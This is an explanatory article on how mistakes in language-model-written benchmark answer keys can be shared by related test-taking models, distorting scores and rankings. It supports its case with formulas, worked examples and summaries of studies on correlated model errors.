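# Errors shared between the model that writes a test and the models that take it

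## How a generator's mistakes can end up in the answer key

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In many benchmarks, a model answers hundreds or thousands of questions, a script compares its answers with an answer key, and the model's score is the share that match. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models.

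Writing a test for language models by hand is slow and expensive, and the test soon becomes less useful because new models answer nearly every question correctly and questions published on the web end up in training data. Researchers have therefore begun using language models to write the tests. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system, BenchMaker, produces a question in 0.38 minutes for half a cent. But the model that writes a question usually supplies the answer too, so if it is mistaken, the answer key is wrong. A related model that takes the test may make the same mistake and get credit for it.

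An *item* is a test question together with its *key*, the answer recorded as correct. A *wrong key* is an incorrect answer recorded as correct. The *generator* is the model that writes the items and usually their keys. A *test-taker* is a model graded on the items, and a *checking model* answers or reviews an item to confirm its key. One model can fill several of these roles. A *family* is a group of models from one developer or built on one base model, which is a model trained on general text that developers then adapt. A *shared error* occurs when two or more models give the same wrong answer to the same question.

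### From topic to score

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, describe the common procedure for choosing what the generator asks about. A researcher gives the generator a short description of the task, and the generator lists attributes that a question might have, such as its topic, with several possible values for each. A program then picks a random combination of values, and the generator writes a question to fit. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, give their generators less freedom. They extract a "domain card" of subfields, terms and constraints from an existing human-made test, and they set quotas for topic, format and difficulty.

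In BenchMaker, the generator writes the question, a line of reasoning, the answer options and finally the letter of the correct option. It checks each part as it goes and starts over if it finds an error. The answer key therefore comes from the generator's own reasoning, with no textbook or expert involved. Some systems do tie the key to a document. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a toolkit for writing questions about brain scans in multiple sclerosis, rejects any item that lacks source evidence.

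Generators write wrong answer keys fairly often. In *SILENCER*, Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge the mathematics keys of seven generators. It accepted 87.7% of them on average, ranging from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B. Those generators date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models would presumably do better on the same material, but people also ask them for harder questions.

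Filtering is supposed to remove the bad items. BenchMaker has the generator answer its own question several times and takes the most common answer. If that differs from the key, the generator compares the two lines of reasoning and picks one. Other builders use different models as checkers. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, September 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write questions with answers. Three other models (Nemotron 3 Super, Gemini Flash 3 and OSS-120b) then scored each pair for accuracy and for fit with the US science standards. The builders dropped every item that the three disagreed on or all rejected. They dropped 89 items because of disagreement, and 2,228 remained.

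No Claude model took that test, so it could not have favored the generator's own family. But OSS-120b was one of the nine test-takers, and it had already approved the answer key for every question. Such overlap is common. In BenchBench, at least five of the six regular generators were also on the panel that answered the questions.

Grading is the simplest step in a multiple-choice test because a script only has to compare letters. That is one reason Yuan and colleagues chose the format for BenchMaker. Open-ended answers need a judge, often another language model, and the judge can have its own biases. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) separately measures how a model's scores change when it writes the test and when it judges the responses. Only the first effect can arise with multiple choice, which makes it the easier case to think about.

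### One wrong key, three test-takers

Take an invented item, for illustration:

> A machine costs $10,000 and loses 10% of its value each year. What is it worth after three years?
> (A) $7,000  (B) $7,290  (C) $7,513  (D) $8,100

The correct answer is B, because each year's loss is 10% of what is left, and 10,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 7,290. Suppose the generator instead subtracts a flat $1,000 a year and records A as the key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of nine widely used tests, found many keys that make this kind of mistake by treating depreciation or percentage growth as a straight line.

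Three test-takers now answer the item.

| Test-taker | Method | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | takes 10% off the remaining value, three times | B | wrong |
| Q | subtracts $1,000, three times | A | right |
| R | takes 10% off the remaining value, but only twice | D | wrong |

P did the sum correctly but gets no point, while Q gets the point because it made the same mistake as the generator. R made a different mistake and also gets no point. Q therefore ranks above P on this item, even though P is better at the task.

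BenchMaker's filter would probably let the item through. If the generator subtracts $1,000 a year every time it answers the question, its repeated answers match the key and the filter finds no conflict. A checking model that makes the same mistake would also confirm the key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that agreement between two models looks the same whether both are right or both have made the same mistake, so a check is informative only to the extent that the two fail differently. *MS-Exam-Gen* acknowledges this limit in its own test, which used a checking model from the generator's family, and treats a pass as a sign of consistency, not of clinical correctness.

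A key can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to any model's mistakes. Suppose the generator had worked out $7,290 but a bug in the script saved the letter C. P, Q and R would all lose the point, as would almost every other model. Such accidents take somewhat more points from a strong model than from a weak one, because the strong model has more correct answers to lose, but on average they don't change the order of the models. When a key repeats the generator's own mistake, models that answer correctly lose points and models that make the same mistake gain them, and enough such keys can make two models change places.

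Answer keys written by people can be wrong too. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred language model, wrong keys in the exam-style test ArabicMMLU limit the score a model can practically reach to about 96%. For *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 keys, and a second model-based review upheld its objections to 125 of them. Dropping those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that one of two tied DeepSeek models moved ahead of the other. All twelve models had been marked wrong on at least 59 of the 125 questions, so those keys had lowered every model's score by the same amount.

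Flawed answer keys lower scores but leave the comparison between models mostly intact, provided the errors in the keys are independent of the test-takers' errors. Human-written tests don't guarantee this. Many people confuse a percentage decline with a flat yearly loss, and some of them write exam questions or the web pages on which developers train models. Still, human examiners and language models make mistakes for rather different reasons, while a generator and a test-taker may have had much the same training, which would make them more likely to share mistakes.

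### Why models make the same mistakes

The most obvious reason models share errors is that they train on much of the same text. Developers use large parts of the public internet, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any such collection contains errors and half-truths. A misconception that appears on thousands of pages can reach models from every company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini tended to miss the same forecasting questions in the same direction. It suggests overlapping training text, tuning on similar kinds of human feedback, and similar internal designs as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

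Mistakes are less likely to spread this way when a fact is obscure and follows no pattern, because models guess and their guesses vary. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. A wrong answer in the key that began as a guess would therefore rarely match another model's answer, or even the generator's own answer on a second try.

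A test can be filtered by having the generator answer its own questions again and dropping those where the new answer differs from the key. This catches most guesses, because the new answer will usually be different, but it misses mistakes that the generator makes every time. A filtered test should therefore contain fewer wrong keys than an unfiltered one, but a larger share of them will be stable mistakes, which other models are more likely to share.

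The generator and a model taking the test can also share errors because developers adapted both from the same base model. Both start out with the base model's errors, and later training may leave many of them in place. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models and found more overlap between models from the same company or with the same base design. They also found that more accurate models make more similar errors even when company and design differ, so a generator from another family can still share errors with the models it tests.

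Models can also pick up mistakes from each other's output. Developers often train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", a practice called distillation. To track how an error spreads this way, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to leave the last entry off a list of eight in about a fifth of their outputs. Before distillation, the students almost never did this. After ordinary training on the teachers' text, they dropped the entry in 19 to 23% of cases, about as often as the teachers. Among methods in which the teacher grades text the student wrote, one passed on most of the error within 42 training steps. Another passed on almost none in that time, although some runs acquired the error with longer training.

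A clipped list is an error of form rather than fact, so the experiment shows that copying can happen but not how often it affects facts. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) provides evidence from particle physics on mistakes that nobody planted. It compared small classifiers trained with and without a teacher. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the taught version repeated more of the teacher's mistakes, though it made far fewer mistakes overall. If language models behave similarly, a student would score higher on a test that its teacher wrote, both because it is more accurate and because it shares some of the mistakes in the answer key.

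*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways two models can be connected. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, with a common design and overlapping training data. A model-written test can be checked for all three connections between its generator and each test-taker.

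The paper, however, studied models as judges, not as question writers. Judges often gave overly high ratings to students trained on text from a related model. This bias was largest when the judge had produced the training text, and smallest when the judge and the producer were distant members of one family. Part of the bias came from style and format, and it was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. The three categories also apply to answer keys, but the measured sizes of the bias do not, because style doesn't affect a script that only compares letters.

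Inheritance is also the hardest of these connections to see from outside. Companies seldom publish what they trained on, and a model trained on a rival's outputs is released under its own maker's name. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a programming benchmark built with DeepSeek models, warns that bias towards a model family gets harder to measure as developers distil from one another's models. A test-taker's company is therefore only a rough guide to whether it might share the generator's mistakes.

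A test's builder, or a sceptical reader, can investigate whether any of this spoils a particular test. They can check whether the generator and the test-takers give the same wrong answers or only get the same questions wrong. They can also check whether the generator's family scores higher than its ability and the test's difficulty would predict. If it does, wrong keys may be the reason, or the generator may have chosen topics it handles well and phrased its questions in a familiar way. Wrong keys may be hard to find, because the models that would do the checking may have made the same mistake.

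## Calculating what wrong keys do to scores and rankings

A short formula shows how much wrong keys can change a model's score. Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key, and *a* the share of correctly keyed items that the model gets right. Let *m* be the model's *matching rate*: among items with wrong keys, the share on which it gives the key's wrong answer. The model earns a point by being right where the key is right, or by matching the key where the key is wrong, so its score *S* is

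S = (1 − e)a + em

Suppose 10% of the keys in a test are wrong. Two models, one related to the generator and one unrelated, both get 80% of the correctly keyed items right. The related model matches 60% of the wrong keys and the unrelated model matches 30%, so the related model scores 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 78% and the unrelated model scores 75%. A second unrelated model gets 83% of the correctly keyed items right but matches only 10% of the wrong keys. It scores 75.7% and ranks below the related model, although it is better than both of the others.

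| Test-taker | a | m | Score if 10% of keys are wrong | Score if 2% of keys are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 0.80 | 0.60 | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| Stranger | 0.80 | 0.30 | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| Better stranger | 0.83 | 0.10 | 75.7% | 81.5% |

With 2% wrong keys, the better stranger correctly ranks first, and the relative leads the equally able stranger by only 0.6 points. The relative overtakes the better stranger when *e* exceeds about 5.7%. In general, a less accurate model outscores a more accurate one when *e* times its lead in *m* exceeds (1 − *e*) times its deficit in *a*.

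Based on o3-mini's verdicts on the mathematics keys, *e* was between 0.07 and 0.18 for the generators that Yuan and colleagues tested in *SILENCER*, so 10% is realistic for models of that period. Even 2% can matter if the models are close. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which concerns tests of picking the right dictionary sense of a word, warns that a few percent of wrong labels decide the order when the leading systems are within a point of each other. By the formula, 2% wrong keys and a difference of 0.5 in matching rate produce a one-point gap.

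### The largest gap that wrong keys can create

If two models are equally accurate on the correctly keyed items, the first term of the formula is the same for both, and their scores differ by *e* times the difference in their matching rates. Matching rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't be larger than *e*. If a model related to the generator leads an equally able unrelated model by eight points on a test with 5% wrong keys, at least three of those points have a cause other than matching the wrong keys.

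"Equally able" has to mean equally accurate on the correctly keyed questions. Two models with the same accuracy over all the questions can end up further apart in score, because a model related to the generator tends to fail on the same questions as the generator. Suppose two models both answer 80% of all questions correctly on a test with 10% wrong keys. One gets every wrongly keyed question wrong in the way the key does, so it scores 90%. The other gets all of those questions right and makes its mistakes elsewhere, so it scores 70%. The gap is 20 points, or 2*e*, and half of it arises because the models fail on different questions, which leaves the first more accurate on the correctly keyed ones.

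Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) reach a similar worst case in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* for a model that marks other models' answers. If a share *r* of its marks are right, a score can be too high or too low by up to 1 − *r*. Without further assumptions, only models whose true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − *r*) are sure to be ranked in the right order. Leading models often differ by a few points or less, so more than 99% of the marks would have to be right to guarantee their order.

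Real tests rarely reach this worst case, which requires one model to match every wrong key and the other to match none. But matching rates do vary widely. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports that when the labels of 211 items were corrected, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained 190 of the items and lost 5, so it can have matched only a handful of the old labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, estimates that 10.5% of the labels are wrong and notes that a model scoring 98.8% must reproduce most of them. By the formula, even a model that made no mistakes on correctly labelled documents would get only 89.5 points from them, so the other 9.3 must come from matching wrong labels, which requires a matching rate of at least 0.89.

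Neither of those tests is model-written, and a high matching rate doesn't change the ranking if every model has it. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, however, Land and Bikel (2026) found a large difference between similar reward models, which developers use in training to rate other models' responses. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they detected, against 38% for its peers. On a test with 5% wrong keys, a difference of that size adds two points to a model's score relative to its peers.

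Land and Bikel could not tell whether the model had trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks or whether its developers had tuned it too closely to them. Either could happen even if the model had no relation to whoever wrote the keys. Their method picks out items on which stronger models do worse, so it would tend to miss wrong keys that the strongest models match.

### When gains and losses cancel

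A wrong key can give a model an undeserved point or deny it a deserved one. Let *r* now stand for the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the model gives the truly correct answer. Its true accuracy over the whole test is (1 − *e*)*a* + *er*, so the error in its score is

S − true accuracy = e(m − r)

Wrong keys raise a model's score if the model matches them more often than it answers those questions correctly, and lower it if the model matches them less often. If the two happen about equally often, the score can be nearly right even though many individual marks are wrong.

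*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of wrong labels in image-recognition tests, reports that correcting the labels on one set of images raised the score of the best of 103 models from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained about nine points because 26% of the answers previously marked wrong were now marked right, and lost about eight because 13% of those previously marked right were now marked wrong. The net change of one point therefore understates the effect of the wrong labels.

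Correcting the labels on a sample from the ImageNet-Hard test also changed the ranking less than it changed the scores. The rank correlation between the old and new orders (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical) was 0.90. If there are no ties, about one pair of models in twenty switched order. A mostly correct ranking can still be wrong about the two models a customer is choosing between.

### Why models do well on keys they wrote themselves

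Yuan and colleagues prove that models do at least as well, on average, with their own keys as with keys from a pool of models. Their proof is for a single question and a pool of *N* models. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y*.

Suppose model *i* writes the key and then answers the question afresh. The two answers agree with a probability equal to the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all possible answers. Call the average of this over all the models E₁. Now suppose that a model *j*, picked at random from the pool, writes the key. Model *i* matches it with a probability equal to the sum of pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y) over all answers. Call the average of this over every choice of *i* and *j* E₂. Since (pᵢ − pⱼ)² = pᵢ² + pⱼ² − 2pᵢpⱼ, the difference between the two averages works out as

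E₁ − E₂ = (1/2N²) Σ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

where the sum runs over every choice of *i* and *j* and every answer *y*. Squares are never negative, so E₁ is at least as large as E₂. They are equal only if all the models have the same probabilities for every answer.

In an invented pool of two models, model 1 always answers A, while model 2 answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. When each model is graded against its own key, model 1 always matches it and model 2 matches it 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so the average is 76%. When the key comes from a model picked at random from the pool, the average is 68%. But model 2 scores higher with model 1's key (60%) than with its own (52%), so the theorem holds for the average over the pool but not for every model in it.

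The proof doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so its result can't identify wrong keys. A model that always gives the right answer and one that always gives the same wrong answer both agree with themselves every time. The result also doesn't compare models from the generator's family with unrelated models. Showing that a generator's key favours its family would require data that the family's answer probabilities overlap more with the generator's than unrelated models' do.

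### Replacing the human key with a model's answers

Kim and colleagues ran the experiment on two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of school, university and professional subjects. The other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options. They chose the most accurate model from each company on HELM and the most accurate model of each base design on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They then used each chosen model's answers in turn as the key and compared every other model's new score with its score under the human key.

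Models weaker than the key-maker generally gained, while stronger ones lost. Among the weaker models, those from the key-maker's company or with its base design often gained most. People wrote the questions, which stayed the same throughout, so the key-maker's choice of topics or phrasing can't explain the result. This makes the comparison a cleaner test of wrong keys than comparing whole benchmarks, although the human key treated as correct also contains mistakes.

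Kim and colleagues plot the gains and losses for each model and use regressions to estimate the average family effect. If one model's answers were used as the key, another model's score would be the share of questions on which the two gave the same answer. After adjusting for accuracy, this share was 1.2 percentage points higher on HELM for two models from the same company than for two from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with further adjustments for size and design, the difference was 5.3 points, and sharing a base design added another 6.0. These figures cover all pairs of models, including many models that nobody would choose to write a key. They also include the advantage related models get from being right on the same questions, as well as from giving the same wrong answers.

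The effect can be far larger for individual pairs of models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 each answer 78.0% of the questions correctly, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*. Kim and colleagues found that the two gave the same answer almost every time, even when both were wrong. If text-unicorn's answers were the key, palmyra-x-v3 would score over 99%, a gain of nearly 22 points. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

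Grading errors can raise weak models' scores and lower strong models' scores even when the models come from unrelated families. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, considers a judge model that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a test-taker's true accuracy is *A*, its expected score is 0.9*A* + 0.3(1 − *A*), or 0.3 + 0.6*A*. A model with a true accuracy of 50% is expected to score 60%, one at 75% to score 75%, and one at 90% to score 84%. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order because the error rates are the same for every test-taker. The order can change only if those rates differ between models, as they do when some models share more of the key-maker's mistakes than others.

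Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to mark the ten best models on HELM as of July 2024, and the ranking changed substantially. They also tried an artificial key that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise gave a randomly chosen wrong answer. This key had about twice as many mistakes but left the ranking almost intact. That is because, with four options and wrong keys scattered at random, a model of true accuracy *A* has an expected score of 0.6*A* + 0.4(1 − *A*)/3, which still rises with *A*. A key's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will rank models, unless one also knows whether its mistakes resemble theirs.

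### Measuring a model that is better than the generator

A perfect model would match none of the wrong keys, so it would score 1 − *e*, where *e* is the fraction of keys that are wrong. With 10% wrong keys it would get 90%, while a copy of the generator that repeated every keyed answer would get 100%. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate model used to make a key on HELM was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 87.6%. A perfect model graded against that key could have scored at most 87.6%.

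Improvement can start to lower a model's score well before the model answers every question correctly. A model gains a point when it corrects its answer to a correctly keyed question. When it corrects its answer to a wrongly keyed one, it loses a point if its old answer matched the key, and otherwise its score stays the same. A model that already gets nearly all the correctly keyed questions right has little left to gain, so further progress mostly lowers its score.

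Dorner and colleagues prove that wrong keys can completely reverse a ranking. Their theorem assumes questions with two options and test-takers that are right wherever the key-maker is right. Suppose the key is right on 90% of questions. One model is right on 20% of the wrongly keyed questions, so its true accuracy is 92%. It matches the key on the other 80% of them, so it scores 98%. A second model is right on 80% of the wrongly keyed questions, so its true accuracy is 98%, but it scores 92%. Real results are less neat because a better model usually still misses some questions that a worse one gets right, and with more than two options a wrong answer may not match the key.

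The accuracy of the keys sets the limit, and it may be higher than the generator's accuracy when it answers questions unaided. A generator that works from a reliable document, or computes the answer with a program, can write correct keys to questions it would often get wrong in an exam. If the key is the generator's own best answer, the limit is the generator's accuracy on those questions.

A builder can pay experts to check a random sample of the marks, then correct the scores using the errors they find. Dorner and colleagues show that this has limited benefit when the test-taker is a frontier model. If the marks are right no more often than the test-taker is, even the best unbiased correction improves precision no more than doubling the expert-checked sample would, however many model-marked questions the builder adds. With 500 expert-checked answers, the estimate would be no more precise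 than one from 1,000 expert-checked answers alone. In their experiments on all of MMLU, with each answer marked right or wrong, the benefit was often well short of a doubling, and exceeded it only when leading models marked the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Marks based on the probability that the marking model gave to each answer helped somewhat more, and took the benefit slightly past a doubling for Llama-3 70B too.

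## Measuring how often models give the same wrong answer

A wrong key gives a test-taker an undeserved point only if the test-taker makes the same mistake as the generator. Several measures describe how often two models make the same mistake, and a pair can look closely related on one measure and unrelated on another. The table below shows five hypothetical models answering ten four-option questions, with wrong answers in bold.

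| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | A | C | B | D | A | B | C | D | A | B |
| Model F | A | C | B | D | A | B | **A** | **B** | **C** | **D** |
| Model G | A | C | B | D | A | **D** | **A** | **B** | **C** | B |
| Model H | A | C | B | D | A | **D** | **B** | **A** | **C** | B |
| Model J | A | C | B | D | A | B | C | D | A | **C** |
| Model K | A | C | B | D | A | B | C | D | **D** | B |

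Four measures give these results for three of the pairs:

| Pair | Raw agreement | Agreement when both are wrong | Error correlation | Chance-adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G | 80% | 3 of 3 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| F and H | 60% | 1 of 3 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| J and K | 80% | no shared misses | −0.11 | −0.07 |

### What each measure hides

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. It is 80% for F and G, which make three identical mistakes, and also 80% for J and K, which never miss the same question. J and K agree because both are nearly always right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

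Agreement when both models are wrong leaves out every question that either model gets right, so accuracy can't inflate it in this way. It distinguishes F and G, which always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, from F and H, which do so one time in three. But it doesn't show how often two models miss the same question, and for accurate models it may depend on only a few questions. It can't be calculated for J and K, because they never miss the same question.

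Error correlation is the correlation between two models' results when each answer is scored 1 if wrong and 0 if right. It shows whether the models miss the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answers. G and H miss the same questions, so F has the same error correlation with both. Error consistency, a similar measure from image recognition research, has the same weakness. Goel and colleagues note that two models would get its highest possible score if they were always wrong but never gave the same answer.

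Goel and colleagues therefore designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, which is the last column of the table. It compares the agreement between two models with what one would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For four-option questions and models with accuracies A₁ and A₂, the expected agreement is A₁A₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/3. F and G are each right 60% of the time, so their expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.053 = 0.413. Their CAPA is (0.8 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413) = 0.66. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

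The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not only its top choice. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their top choices differ, although the models hardly disagree. CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products, which gives an observed agreement of about 0.5, whereas comparing only their top choices would give 0.

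CAPA has a drawback for studying wrong keys, because it also counts agreement on right answers. F and H score 0.32 although they give the same wrong answer only as often as chance would predict. Both do better on the first five questions than on the later ones, which is enough to raise their score. A positive CAPA can therefore mean only that two models have trouble with the same questions.

What decides a score on a model-written test is the matching rate. If the generator's key is simply the answer it would give in an exam, then

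matching rate = (share of the generator's misses that the test-taker also misses) × (agreement when both are wrong)

If F had written the answer key, G would match 3/4 × 1 = 75% of its wrong answers, while H would match 3/4 × 1/3 = 25%. The first factor is the share of F's wrong answers where the other model is also wrong. It can't exceed 1, so the matching rate can't exceed the rate of agreement when both models are wrong. A test builder who reports that agreement rate as the matching rate will usually overstate the problem.

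### How the number of options sets the chance level

If two models both miss a question with *k* options and choose at random among the wrong ones, they match with probability 1/(k − 1). The probability is one in three with four options and one in nine with ten. On a true-or-false test, two models that are both wrong always match, so their agreement can't be used to measure shared errors. When the number of options varies across a test, the chance level is the average of 1/(k − 1) over its questions. When models write their answers freely, the chance level is close to zero, so a match on a wrong answer is much stronger evidence that their errors are related.

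Some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options is absurd, two models that choose at random between the other two will match half the time. A good exam writer also tries to include a wrong answer that catches people who half understand the subject. Agreement above 1/(k − 1) therefore shows that the models tend to choose the same wrong options, but the cause may be the question more than the models' common history.

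### Overlap on two public leaderboards

The largest study of this kind is by Kim and colleagues, who used the same two leaderboards as in their model-as-key experiment. They calculated how often each pair of models agrees when both are wrong, then used a regression to estimate how much this rate rises with each feature of a pair when the other features stay the same.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
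| Options per question | mostly ten | four |
| Mean agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Chance level | 13% | 33% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base design | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The two averages differ mainly because the questions had different numbers of options. Measured as a fraction of the distance from chance to complete agreement, the averages are 34% for Hugging Face and 40% for HELM.

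These results also allow a rough estimate of the matching rate. Kim and colleagues report a second figure: of the questions that at least one of two models missed, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, it was about 24% on HELM. Suppose each model misses a share *w* of all questions, and both give the same wrong answer on a share *s*. Since they match on 60% of their shared misses, both miss s/0.60 of the questions, and at least one of them misses 2w − s/0.60. Then

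s = 0.24 × (2w − s/0.60), which gives s ≈ 0.34w

An average model would therefore match about a third of the wrong answers given by an average model from an unrelated company. The same calculation for the Hugging Face leaderboard gives 0.30. At that rate, even a model unrelated to the one that wrote the test is marked correct on many questions where the answer key is wrong.

On HELM, accuracy predicted agreement more strongly than family did. The regression predicts that two average models from one company would agree on about 62% of the questions they both missed, while two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would agree on about 74%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing both a company and a base design raised predicted agreement more than high accuracy did. That leaderboard includes many models that different people adapted from the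 same few base models, which may explain why the effect of family is clearer there. The regressions explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so knowing a pair's companies and accuracies still leaves a good deal of uncertainty about its overlap.

Kim and colleagues extended the comparison to numerical grades by having 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, then correlated these differences between pairs of models. For models of average quality from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. It was only 0.02 higher when both models came from the same company, an increase not statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of the correlation would arise even if the models' errors were unrelated, because any error in the human rating affects both models' differences.

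### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The trend was clearer in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Unusual internal designs did not seem to reduce similarity much. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions than on easier ones, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

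In the same study, nine judge models used their own knowledge to mark 39 other models' written answers as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with a human key, the Llama model did better, at 51% against 41%. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge, as measured by CAPA, got better marks than their accuracy would predict. The partial correlations between similarity and marks, controlling for accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

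Equally able models may also choose the same wrong option because they have reached the same stage of partial understanding. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 models to 31,554 multiple-choice questions. In one science question whose answer is the Sun, models with some knowledge of the subject tended to choose Saturn. On average across the questions, knowing which option a model chose gave about twice as much information about its ability as knowing only whether it was right. Ranking the models by their wrong answers alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their full results (rank correlation 0.94).

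A company's leading models tend to be close in ability, so they might choose the same wrong options even if they had no training data in common. A fair comparison would therefore match each model related to the one that wrote the test with an unrelated model of about the same accuracy.

### Newer models on law and science questions

Most of the models in those leaderboard studies are from 2024 or earlier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) covers 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. On 305 four-option questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

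The 87% figure is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60% for pairs. If it is the average share of erring models that chose the most popular wrong option, then a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and three models choosing at random among three wrong options would average 63%. The overlap is still large, but subtracting one third from 87% would not give the excess over chance.

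The study also took a majority vote of all 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. That gap doesn't prove that the models' errors overlap, because a strong model can beat a group of weaker ones even when their errors are independent. But the models averaged about 75%, and if 15 models of that accuracy had made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote scored lower because the models were often wrong on the same questions, which limits what a panel of checking models can achieve.

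Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that models were grouped by similar ability rather than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this measure favors that result because it counts shared correct answers as well as shared errors. Given the three models' accuracies, Opus would agree with Gemini on about 79% of questions and with Sonnet on about 71% even if all their errors were independent. The grouping therefore can't show whether models from the same company share more errors than other models do.

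Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, made a smaller comparison across companies, using 46 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, each with four options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 15 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%, compared with 31% expected by chance). GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both missed (71%, compared with 38%), and the same as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50%, compared with 27%). Ding's chance levels account for each model's tendency to favor certain letters. All three counts are small, and the Opus result could be luck, but they suggest that overlap between companies has continued into newer models.

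### Matching the key to questions about invented concepts

People wrote the questions in all of these studies. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, July 2024) tested whether models choose the answers that other models marked as correct on questions that have no true answer. The researchers had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects and mark one option as correct. GPT-4o, for example, wrote a question about which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith", a religion that doesn't exist.

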